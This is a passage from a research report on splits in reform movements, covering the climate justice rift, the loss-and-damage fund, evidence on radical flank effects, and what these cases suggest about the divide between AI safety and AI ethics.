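The United States has produced roughly a fifth of all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since 1850. If it owed the same share of what developing countries will need by 2030, its bill would be $40 billion a year, based on a low estimate of $200 billion a year in total. It pledged $17.5 million to the fund in 2023. In July of that year, a congressman asked John Kerry, the American climate envoy, whether the country would pay climate reparations, and Kerry answered, "No, under no circumstances."

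### Two networks at Copenhagen

The Climate Action Network (CAN), formed in 1989, was for many years the main alliance of environmental groups at the UN climate talks. *The fracturing of the climate network* (Busby, 2015) describes how its members used the language of science and tried to influence officials through lobbying and technical competence. A rival alliance, Climate Justice Now!, formed at the Bali climate conference in December 2007. Its founders included Friends of the Earth International, the peasant movement La Via Campesina, the Malaysia-based Third World Network and the Indigenous Environmental Network, which came out of the American environmental justice movement.

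The founders wanted rich countries to repay a "climate debt" to poor ones and leave fossil fuels in the ground. They also rejected carbon trading, which many mainstream groups accepted. The two alliances had real disagreements about the remedy and very few members in common.

The Climate Action Network (CAN) and the climate justice groups differed more in money and access than in nationality, since CAN had members in poor countries and many climate justice activists were European. CAN's members included WWF and Greenpeace, which could afford to send policy specialists to every round of talks, and it had spoken for environmental groups at the UN for years. Many of the justice groups had come from campaigns on development and trade, and some had tried to shut down summits, as protesters did at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle.

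As many as 100,000 people marched during the Copenhagen conference in December 2009. Hadden's *Networks in Contention* (2015) describes police arresting more than 700 people after a few protesters smashed windows and spray-painted buildings. Climate justice marchers who had escaped arrest chanted about half a mile from the other activists. Days later, other protesters tried to enter the conference centre to hold a "people's assembly". The conference organisers then shut out most campaigners for the final days, including accredited delegates from Friends of the Earth, one of the few groups with ties to both alliances.

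Busby, following Hadden, attributes the restrictions to the protests. Overcrowding also contributed, because about 45,000 people had registered for a building that held 15,000. Mainstream lobbyists still had reason to feel that they had lost access because of other people's tactics.

### How partners shaped tactics

Hadden, a political scientist, wanted to know why some groups at Copenhagen protested while others lobbied. She mapped the ties between organisations, interviewed campaigners and spent hundreds of hours watching them work. She argues that a group's tactics depend on which other groups it works with.

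Suppose two development charities join the climate campaign in 2008 with similar views. One starts working with CAN members, who explain the draft treaty and introduce the charity to negotiators. The other shares an office with protest groups and learns how to plan a blockade and find a lawyer for those arrested. Each gets information and resources from its partners and comes to see their tactics as normal. By 2009 the two charities could be on opposite sides without having disagreed about climate policy.

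Hadden tested this statistically and found that groups with more ties in 2008 to organisations that had used protest were more likely to use it themselves in 2009. She also checked other explanations, such as groups learning about protests from the media, and Busby thinks she largely ruled them out. Because she measured the ties a year earlier, the 2009 protests can't have caused them. But a group that was already becoming more radical might have chosen radical partners for that reason, and the one-year gap can't fully exclude this.

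Busby also wanted finer categories. Hadden's definition of contentious action ranged from demonstrations to property damage and violence, although CAN members were comfortable with the occasional peaceful march. He doubted that separating peaceful protest from property damage and violence would change her findings much.

The climate movement split while it was growing rapidly. Hadden (2015), in *The Emergence of a Divided Civil Society Network*, found that divisions deepened as more groups joined, and concluded that the network, small and cohesive for most of its history, fragmented under the pressure. This is what the organisation and timing explanation predicts. But growth doesn't explain what the groups disagreed about. The newcomers had brought a different view of climate change with them from their earlier campaigns.

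### How the mainstream groups took up the demand

The phrase "loss and damage" entered the UN climate negotiations in the 2007 Bali Action Plan. At first it was mainly island states and other poor countries that demanded money. By 2012 mainstream groups had joined them. That year ActionAid, CARE and WWF published *Tackling the Limits to Adaptation*, which called for an international system to deal with loss and damage, including compensation.

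They reasoned that governments had cut emissions too little and too late for adaptation to prevent all the harm. Like Al Gore's change of mind about adaptation, this change of belief followed a failure to cut emissions. It is hard to separate from a change in the movement's leadership, because CAN appointed a Lebanese director, Wael Hmaidan, the same year. But CARE and WWF, which still got most of their money from rich countries, also supported the demand.

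In November 2013, days before the Warsaw climate conference, Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. Developing countries' negotiators walked out of a late-night session on loss and damage. The next day about 800 campaigners left the conference in protest at its lack of progress. Four years after the Copenhagen conference, lobbying groups such as WWF, Greenpeace and Oxfam walked out alongside climate justice groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Pan African Climate Justice Alliance.

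Governments responded with the Warsaw International Mechanism, a body that gathers knowledge and coordinates help but has no fund of its own. In the 2015 Paris Agreement they gave loss and damage its own article, separate from adaptation. At American insistence, they added a clause to the accompanying decision saying that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". When they signed or ratified the agreement, several island states declared that they were not giving up any rights under international law.

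The clause probably made a fund easier to agree on, because rich countries could now pay without admitting fault. Even so, they blocked a proposal for one in Glasgow in 2021. The following year, floods killed more than 1,700 people in Pakistan, which was chairing the main group of developing countries. Late in the 2022 conference in Egypt, the European Union dropped its opposition, and governments agreed to create a fund focused on particularly vulnerable countries. They formally established it on the first day of the 2023 conference in Dubai.

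### Who gets the credit

Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, a Nepali Times article, credits the fund to three decades of lobbying by developing countries. Climate justice activists tend to claim some of the credit too. Tetet Lauron, who spoke for women's groups at a meeting of the fund's board in July 2026, said, "We fought for this Fund." But Busby called the justice network's achievements at Copenhagen "pretty slim pickings". By his account, it persuaded a few governments, such as those of Bolivia and Venezuela, to use its language, and moderate campaigners later adopted the phrase "climate justice".

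Awale's account fits the dates best. The island states proposed their pool 16 years before Climate Justice Now! existed, and developing countries kept asking for one when few campaigners supported it. The justice groups deserve more credit for making mainstream campaigners comfortable with talk of debt and historical responsibility. Busby was writing in 2015, too early to see what effect that change in language might have.

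### Pledges, payments and needs

The fund's finances are small by any measure.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledges by September 2026 | $822 million |
| Money received by 7 July 2026 | $474 million |
| Pledges with a signed agreement, not yet paid | $128 million |
| Pledges without a signed agreement | $197 million |
| Money set aside for the first projects | $342 million |
| Requests from developing countries | $2.8 billion |
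| Estimated need each year by 2030 | $200–400 billion |

The pledge total comes from Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026). The July figures come from Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) and don't add up exactly to the later total. The money received includes about $27 million in promissory notes that the fund has not yet cashed. A representative of Indigenous peoples told the board that nearly half of the promised money had not arrived, but on these figures the share was about 40%.

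The estimate of need comes from an expert group cited by Eco Ltd Group, a consultancy. If it is right, all the money governments have pledged would cover 18 to 36 hours of loss and damage in 2030. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as loss and damage, but no plausible definition would close the gap.

By the end of November 2026, the fund had not paid for any projects. Its staff had finished processing requests from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti by July, but the board postponed its first approvals to a meeting on 15–18 December. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that members from rich countries had wanted to wait even longer.

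The fund's first emergency was in Nepal. On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of rock and ice caused floods that killed more than 1,400 people and did an estimated $2.7 billion of damage. Nepal asked for $20 million, the most a country could request for one project. On 22 October the board provisionally set the money aside, but Nepal still had to submit a full proposal for the board's approval. In Fill The Fund's statement *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), campaigners complained that it had taken seven weeks of pressure just to get the board to hold an emergency meeting.

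A shortage of money could also divide the countries the fund is meant to help. The board has money for about one-eighth of what they have requested, so it has to choose between them. The member from Belize said the board should not make countries compete for "a place in the queue", and the member from the Cook Islands warned of unhelpful competition between regions. So far they have blamed rich countries for the shortage, not each other.

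### The World Court's opinion and the Antalya conference

Vanuatu reopened the question of liability at the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. A group of Pacific law students had begun campaigning in 2019 for an opinion from the court, and Vanuatu took up the idea. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what countries must do about climate change and what legal consequences they face if they fail.

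The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 that countries have duties under general international law, as well as under the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. A country that breaches those duties may have to stop what it is doing and pay full reparation. The court rejected large emitters' argument that the climate treaties replaced the ordinary rules about responsibility for harm, so the Paris clause protected them less than they had hoped.

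The opinion is not binding, and the court did not order anyone to pay. A country that sued would still have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between another country's wrongful conduct and its own losses. That link is difficult to prove because almost every country has contributed to warming and a flood has several causes. But the opinion strengthens the argument that rich countries' payments are a debt.

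Rich countries have not accepted that position. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, developing countries wanted governments to call for larger contributions from rich countries and to tell the fund to prepare faster ways of paying out money after a disaster. The European Union, Britain, Canada and New Zealand wanted to give the fund no guidance. Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026) reports that the final decision left out both demands and only encouraged the fund's board to learn from its experience, including its response to Nepal.

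The conference's main political agreement, the "Antalya pact", collapsed. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. It was written for Third World Network, which has long argued that rich countries press for emission cuts while avoiding payment. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries also rejected the pact, which lacked clear commitments on both finance and fossil fuels. Countries that suffer loss and damage have good reason to want both kinds of commitment, and they do not always side with other developing countries.

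### What the campaigners still disagree about

The old rift is now hard to detect in what campaigners say about the fund. In October 2026 Tasneem Essop, CAN's executive director, said that rich countries could not treat their obligations "as a matter of goodwill". Justice groups had told the fund's board much the same in July. The rift has also partly closed in the jobs campaigners hold. Harjeet Singh, who leads the Fill the Fund campaign, worked on climate for ActionAid and then for CAN. CAN and an alliance of climate justice groups also share the speaking time that the UN gives environmental organisations.

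Most of the remaining conflict over control is between governments. Developing countries hold 14 of the board's 26 seats, but the board decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a four-fifths vote. Even if all 14 voted together, they would need at least seven members from rich countries to join them, so a majority of seats does not give these challengers control of the board's decisions.

The World Bank's role causes further trouble. Developing countries resisted making the Bank the fund's temporary host and trustee, partly because the United States is its largest shareholder, but accepted it in 2023 as part of the deal. The Bank holds the money. Recipients must have financial and environmental safeguards equivalent to those of the big development banks, and the Bank must be satisfied with the process for judging them. The fund's board adopted a process, but Hong reports that the Bank disagrees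 with it. In July the dispute held up even small grants to help countries prepare their applications. Donors have a reasonable interest in preventing fraud, but a poor country's own agencies may find the standards hard to meet. *From Plans to Action* (Mwale, Gaulin and White, 2026) describes one concession, a decision that lets national governments receive money directly as budget support.

Carbon markets still divide climate campaigners. The Environmental Defense Fund and some other mainstream groups support trading under strict rules, while many climate justice groups reject it on principle, as they did in Bali. The disagreement now affects money for vulnerable countries too. Thwaites (2026) notes in *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* that a 2% levy on an earlier UN carbon market raised $222 million for the Adaptation Fund, a separate UN fund, which will also receive 5% of the proceeds from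 a new market under the Paris Agreement. Supporters of trading can argue that poor countries would otherwise go without this money. Justice campaigners answer that rich governments should pay from public budgets, and suggest redirecting money from military spending and fossil fuel subsidies.

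## Do splits help or hurt reform?

Moderate reformers can gain a little public support, at least for a few weeks, when more radical campaigners are active. Support for the policy that both groups want rises less reliably and sometimes falls. Open hostility between the groups has occasionally helped moderates win over politicians, but it has also wrecked organisations. Most of this evidence comes from movements whose members share a cause and differ over tactics, so it applies only partly to splits over which problem matters most.

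### How radicals could affect moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for how radicals help or harm the moderates in their movement. One way they could help is through contrast. A group that wants to march through the city centre looks more reasonable to someone who has just read about another group smashing windows there.

The other is a bargaining threat, which works on officials and companies instead of the public. Suppose a moderate group's demand would cost a company $5 million, and radicals' blockades cost it $8 million a year. If accepting the demand would reduce the blockade damage to $1 million, the company saves $2 million in the first year. But if the blockades would continue regardless, accepting raises that year's costs from $8 million to $13 million. So the threat helps moderates only if the company believes that a deal with them will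 calm the radicals, which is harder to believe when the radicals are calling the moderates sell-outs.

Radicals can also harm moderates through guilt by association. This may have happened at Copenhagen, where mainstream climate lobbyists lost access after other people's protests.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines tested his idea by studying donations to seven major American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists the outside sources Haines counted, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government.

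Haines found that the movement's outside income grew as Black radicals became more active, although many people believed the radicals had provoked a white backlash that damaged the whole movement. Haines also found that moderates such as the National Urban League benefited most in the late 1960s. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had taken up the slogan "Black Power", lost much of its outside support.

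The timing fits a positive flank effect but can't prove one. In the same years, television showed police attacking peaceful marchers, Congress passed major civil rights laws, and the federal government began spending heavily on poverty. Any of these could have brought moderates more money without help from radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that the cause may run the other way, with radicals turning to extreme tactics because moderates are winning all the attention.

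It is also hard to say who the radicals were. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, cites Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as an example of a radical group in Haines's research, but by the late 1960s King seemed moderate beside Black Power leaders.

### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues avoided the problem of timing by randomly assigning which radicals people read about. In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about an invented animal advocacy group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, drenched streets and delivery trucks in animal blood and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations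 against cruelty to farm animals.

People who had read about radical tactics rated their support for the peaceful group at 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.01 among those who had read about moderate tactics. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two invented climate groups, the scores were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. In both experiments, radical tactics also made the peaceful group seem less radical and easier to identify with, as the contrast explanation predicts.

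In the animal experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the peaceful group gained.

Radical aims, unlike radical tactics, had little effect on support for moderates. Wanting to abolish the use of animals for food lowered support for the first group by 1.93 points, twice as much as its tactics did, but support for the peaceful group hardly changed. In the climate experiment, a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year did not increase support for the moderates either. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its stated aims.

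Their method may favour contrast, as they acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a petition in June may just remember climate activists as a nuisance.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether moderates gain. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French adults read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch and colleagues (2024) report two experiments. In the first, a violent flank raised support for the moderates from 3.36 to 4.12 out of 7. In the second, it lowered support for the radicals but did not raise support for the moderates.

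Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the first of these with 127 Americans and found almost no difference. This casts doubt on the large gain that Dasch and colleagues reported, but not on the much smaller one in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, because a study would need about 1,600 people to detect a gain that small reliably. The French experiment was easily big enough, so its result is harder to dismiss.

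Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 systematic review of this research found that radicals usually raise or lower support for moderates, according to a summary in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. It also found that support is more likely to fall when the radicals are violent. But in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, the radicals threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, and the moderates still gained support. The review may also overstate how common these effects are, because journals tend to prefer positive results. The French experiment circulated as a preprint and Kane's replication as a web page.

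### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Real protests are a better guide to what the public will do, although they raise the problem of timing again. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey a representative sample beforehand, and 1,415 of them answered again afterwards. *Nature Sustainability* later published a version of the study.

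Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise is weak evidence on its own, because a UN climate conference began the day before the protests and was in the news throughout. Social Change Lab relies more on a comparison between individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if the link is causal, the protests explain only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

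Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could easily have been chance. Support for those policies rose over the fortnight, which Social Change Lab attributes mostly to the conference. It argues that the conference can't explain the link with Friends of the Earth, since extra climate news should have produced a similar link with policy support. This is reasonable, but people who began to follow news about campaigners in particular might have become more aware of both groups. The survey may also have created some of the contrast by asking about both groups together.

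*Do protests work?*, a critical review of the evidence on protest, found that Social Change Lab's literature review was well supported in its main claims but overstated the strength of some evidence. In 2025 Grist reported on another review that found real-life evidence of the flank effect, but its example was the same week of protests on the M25, so it adds no independent support.

In Germany, the effect of radical climate protests on attitudes to moderate activists depended on the news outlet's politics and soon faded. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments to find out how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mainly held authorised marches. Every ten extra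 articles about Last Generation in the previous month raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7% in left-leaning outlets and lowered them by 5% in right-leaning ones.

Over longer periods the benefit disappeared. Left-leaning readers warmed to Fridays for Future as coverage of climate protests accumulated, but only half as quickly when the articles were about Last Generation. People who write comments are more politically engaged than most readers, so the study probably exaggerates how divided the public was. But it suggests that a survey taken a week or two after a protest, like the one in Britain, measures the effect near its peak.

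### Does the policy gain?

Two of the researchers behind the flank experiments had earlier found that extreme protest could damage a cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. When protesters blocked highways or vandalised property, people supported the movement less, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. In the French experiment, extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests reduced it further.

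Other experiments found a backlash only against the activists. Simpson and colleagues saw no change in people's views on climate policy or in their willingness to eat less meat. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar results from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. In a survey experiment by Joly and colleagues, people disliked obstructive protests but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. Radical tactics reliably make the activists who use them unpopular, but the effect on the cause varies from study to study and is seldom positive.

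Opinion polls may miss the most important consequences, which occur in elections and governments. In a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests shifted news coverage and political debate from civil rights to law and order. To estimate their effect on the 1968 election, Wasow used rainfall in April, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets, so wetter places had less violence for reasons unrelated to their politics. He concluded that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the election. His estimate assumes that rain in April affected votes in November only by preventing riots.

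The violent protests Wasow studied were mostly riots, which no organisation planned as a way to help moderates. Armed groups that want the same change as a peaceful campaign are a closer comparison. In 2015 Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from around the world and found that armed struggles alongside them brought no overall benefit. The armed struggles were also associated with lower participation in the peaceful campaigns, which reduced their chances of success.

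Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won its demand. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) are more cautious about that claim in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. The number of British newspaper articles that mentioned oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of the group. But only 17 of the 250 people they surveyed in July 2023 could say with reasonable accuracy what the group wanted.

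That summer, public opinion turned against a ban on new licences, mainly because Conservative voters changed their minds. The Conservative government had been using the group to justify new licences, and one minister called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil". Support for a ban had recovered by February 2025, and the Labour government adopted the policy. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to know whether either party's position would have been different without the protests. Ministers also cited the group when they passed tougher protest laws, which apply to moderate campaigners too.

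Radicals may help a policy more by drawing attention to it than by persuading anyone. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, but the protests made home insulation a much more prominent issue. Rogers credits more moderate groups with turning that attention into policy changes. Drawing attention this way is more likely to work for a neglected issue than for climate change as a whole, which most British people already knew and cared about.

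### When the two wings attack each other

Moderates may gain more from a radical flank if they criticise it. *They're going too far* describes an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. The moderates gained nothing when they endorsed those actions. But the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without criticising anyone, so criticism may strengthen the contrast with radicals without being essential to it.

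Some moderates have deliberately exploited a division. From the late 1950s, women's groups in Texas campaigned for an amendment to the state constitution guaranteeing equal legal rights. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) found that conflict within the movement helped them get it. Kretschmer explains that self-proclaimed moderates presented themselves and the "radicals" as enemies, which was largely a pretence, and offered conservative lawmakers a narrow bill as the safer choice. Texan voters approved the amendment in 1972, the same year Congress approved a federal Equal Rights Amendment, so the state lawmakers may also have been responding to a national change. Kretschmer regards the tactic as a last resort for movements that face a hostile government.

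Leaders can also attack each other in public while understanding that they help each other. Ghaziani and Kretschmer write that Malcolm X accused Martin Luther King of wanting to be part of the white man's world. But in February 1965, while King was in jail in Selma, Alabama, Malcolm X told King's wife, Coretta, that white people might be more willing to listen to her husband if they realised what the alternative was.

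William Gamson's study of American protest groups is the best-known evidence that infighting is harmful. According to Kretschmer, he concluded that groups that couldn't manage their conflicts failed in their aims, and that splits led directly to failure. Splits and failure did occur together, but members of a failing group have more to argue about, so failure may have caused some of the splits. Gamson also studied individual organisations, and a reform can succeed even after an organisation that supports it breaks up. The coalition behind the 1982 disarmament rally quarrelled for months before drawing nearly a million people.

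Internal arguments can improve a movement. Ghaziani's 2008 study of national gay and lesbian marches, which Kretschmer summarises, found that disputes among the organisers gave marginalised members a way to be heard and helped produce more inclusive plans. This required leaders who answered criticism. Similarly, the Sierra Club started its environmental justice programme in response to the 1990 letters to the American conservation groups.

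In the letters, the challengers accused the mainstream groups, whereas the Austrian experiment and the Texas campaign tested what happens when moderates disown radicals. A moderate group that criticises vandalism reassures people who dislike vandals. A mainstream group whose allies call it racist has no such advantage, and may lose supporters who believe the charge. The benefits of distancing are therefore poor evidence that challengers' attacks help mainstream groups.

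### Tactics and priorities

The campaigners in most of these studies agree about the problem. Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil both want Britain to burn less oil, so someone put off by one can support the other without changing their mind about the climate. In many splits within other movements, though, the two sides want people to work on different problems. A resident of a polluted neighbourhood who asks the Sierra Club to fight a toxic dump is asking it to take on a different problem, rather than making a more extreme demand for wilderness.

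Contrast should help moderates less when their challengers have different priorities. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics helped moderates but radical aims did not, and challengers with different priorities often use conventional tactics such as open letters and lawsuits. Politicians may pay more attention to aims than the public does. In the nineteenth-century United States, legislators seem to have given married women control of their own property partly because it looked moderate beside feminists' more radical demands. But those feminists also wanted property rights, so legislators could hope to satisfy them with less than they had asked for, whereas protecting a forest would not reduce pressure from people who want a dump cleaned up.

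Guilt by association may carry over more easily, because it depends on whether outsiders think two groups belong together. Simpson and colleagues suggest that flank effects could spread between neighbouring movements, such as environmentalism and animal rights, but they did not test this.

Competition for attention matters more when priorities differ. In April 2023 the climate group Extinction Rebellion, which had largely given up disruption, held a march in London at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil still got more newspaper coverage that month. The marchers could at least hope that this coverage would help their shared cause. If Just Stop Oil had been campaigning about a different problem, the marchers would have lost the attention and gained nothing.

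None of the experiments or surveys described here involved AI campaigners, so their arguments about radical flanks rest on analogy. Transformer reports that PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, forbids its members to break the law, while other activists have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would make serious safety organisations look like allies of "crackpot protesters". Rogers thinks radicals could draw attention that helps everyone or discredit the whole movement, especially if they turn violent. This debate is about tactics within AI safety. An AI ethics researcher who writes a paper criticising the field's priorities is doing something different from blocking a road, and the research on road-blockers gives little reason to expect the paper to make safety researchers more popular.

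## How far do these comparisons carry over to AI?

The older movements are better evidence of which remedies can fail than of what AI researchers should do. The steps that repaired earlier rifts often depended on conditions missing in AI, such as a mainstream side that everyone could identify or decades for people to change their minds. Some of the earlier rifts also resemble a dispute within AI safety more than the one between AI safety and AI ethics.

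### The argument step by step

Anyone who recommends a remedy for AI because it worked in another movement is making an argument from analogy:

1. Rifts in earlier reform movements formed in certain ways.
2. Certain steps repaired them, at least in part.
3. The split between AI safety and AI ethics is similar to those rifts in the ways that matter.
4. The same steps would therefore help to repair it.

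The third premise is the weakest. A similarity matters only if it concerns what made the step work. For example, the 2011 influenza agreement gave poorer countries enforceable promises of vaccine. The dispute behind it was a lot like the AI one, since both were about whether to focus on a feared catastrophe or existing inequality. But Indonesia got those promises because it could withhold virus samples that rich countries needed, and AI ethics researchers have nothing comparable to withhold from safety researchers.

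The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true, because outside events may have contributed to the outcome. Developing countries had lobbied for about 30 years before governments agreed to a loss-and-damage fund, but the agreement came months after catastrophic floods in Pakistan. Nobody knows whether the lobbying would have succeeded that year without the floods.

A single case can refute a general rule. The dispute over California's carbon market shows that hiring more people of color does not always end a rift, so anyone who expects it to end the one between AI safety and AI ethics has to explain why AI would be different.

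Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and defends modest uses of history like this report's. Critics object that AI is software with countless uses, developed by private companies and hard to monitor. Hatz replies that history can also supply concepts, warn against mistakes and make ambitious proposals thinkable, even without a close match. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, apparently because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance. People who design AI treaties can learn from that even if computer chips are not like uranium. But they have to assume that rival governments would be suspicious for the same reason, so even a warning needs some similarity.

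### Which AI dispute does each case resemble?

| Older dispute | Closest AI dispute | Who resembles the challengers | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation groups and environmental justice activists | AI safety and AI ethics | Ethics researchers | Ethics researchers have their own conferences and many have prestigious posts |
| Mainstream feminists and women of color | AI safety and AI ethics | Ethics researchers | The two AI communities also disagree about whether the main danger exists |
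| Cutting emissions and adapting to climate change | Future and present harm | People working on present harm | In AI, it is the challengers who call the other side a distraction |
| Pandemic security and global health equity | Future and present harm | People working on present harm | Governments fought over vaccine doses, which AI has no equivalent of |
| Arms controllers and anti-nuclear activists | Insiders and pause campaigners within AI safety | Pause campaigners | The nuclear freeze had one stable demand |
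| Animal welfare reformers and abolitionists | Insiders and pause campaigners within AI safety | Pause campaigners | Reformers can count the hens that leave cages |

The climate comparison carries over only in part. Adaptation, like AI ethics, deals with damage that people already suffer, but safety researchers have proposed adaptation too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from climate policy. It distinguishes between changing which AI capabilities exist or who can use them, and reducing the harm that follows once people have them.

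Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secrets. The AI developer could train its model to refuse such requests, which would change the capability. The company could adapt by making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise the emails, or planting false documents on its servers so that a thief learns less. Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important as more people can afford to build powerful systems. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

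The paper applies adaptation both to election manipulation and to the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. An ethics researcher who persuades a company to withdraw a biased hiring program is preventing present harm at its source. The choice between preventing harm and adapting to it is therefore separate from the choice between working on present and future harm. Safety researchers could fully embrace adaptation and still neglect discrimination, so the end of the climate movement's taboo on adaptation is a poor model for ending the AI rift.

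The nuclear and animal cases are closer to an argument about tactics within AI safety. Safety advocates have traditionally played what Transformer calls an "inside game", taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Others now want public pressure. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. If that crowd was typical, the campaigners are demographically similar to the insiders, so this dispute, like the one among animal advocates, probably comes more from disagreement over strategy than from exclusion.

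Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* gives two reasons why a popular campaign would work less well for AI than for other causes. First, useful demands keep changing, so a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would soon have been out of date. Second, campaigners can't tell whether they are succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and adjust their demands.

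Leicht also fears that people who join because of discrimination, inequality or the environment would take over the movement. These are largely the concerns of AI ethics, so a popular movement could bring safety and ethics closer together but deepen the split within safety. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. If he is right, safety researchers won't protect their priorities by staying out of politics.

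### Was there ever one movement?

In her July 2023 post *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, the linguist Emily Bender rejects the idea of a split altogether. She argues that a schism divides something that was once whole, and that AI safety and AI ethics were never united.

Bristow and colleagues, who cite the post, agree that the communities have separate roots and that many of their members have hardly interacted. They see this as a cause of the hostility, because people with different academic habits talk past one another. Outsiders can imagine a unity that insiders never felt. Häggström recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had believed only months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Aaronson then compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the feuding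 groups in a Monty Python film. The joke relies on the two groups being almost identical, and Bender denies that the AI communities are.

Bender is right about the history, but people can dispute each other's priorities without ever having shared an organisation, and several older rifts also involved groups with separate origins. One of the groups that wrote to the conservation organisations in 1990 had begun by campaigning for poor tenants. Many Black and Chicana feminists came from movements of their own, and many climate justice groups came from campaigns on trade and development.

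Her objection affects which lessons apply. Splits inside the National Organization for Women or Students for a Democratic Society are weak guides to AI, because members of those groups had common rules and leaders to fight over. Environmental groups that backed lawsuits and platforms together while remaining separate organizations are better models. But even that kind of cooperation requires some respect for the other side's cause, and Bristow and colleagues cite Bender's post as an example of dismissing safety researchers' concerns as worthless. Someone who sees no value in those concerns has little reason to want an alliance, whatever the communities' history.

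### What is different about AI

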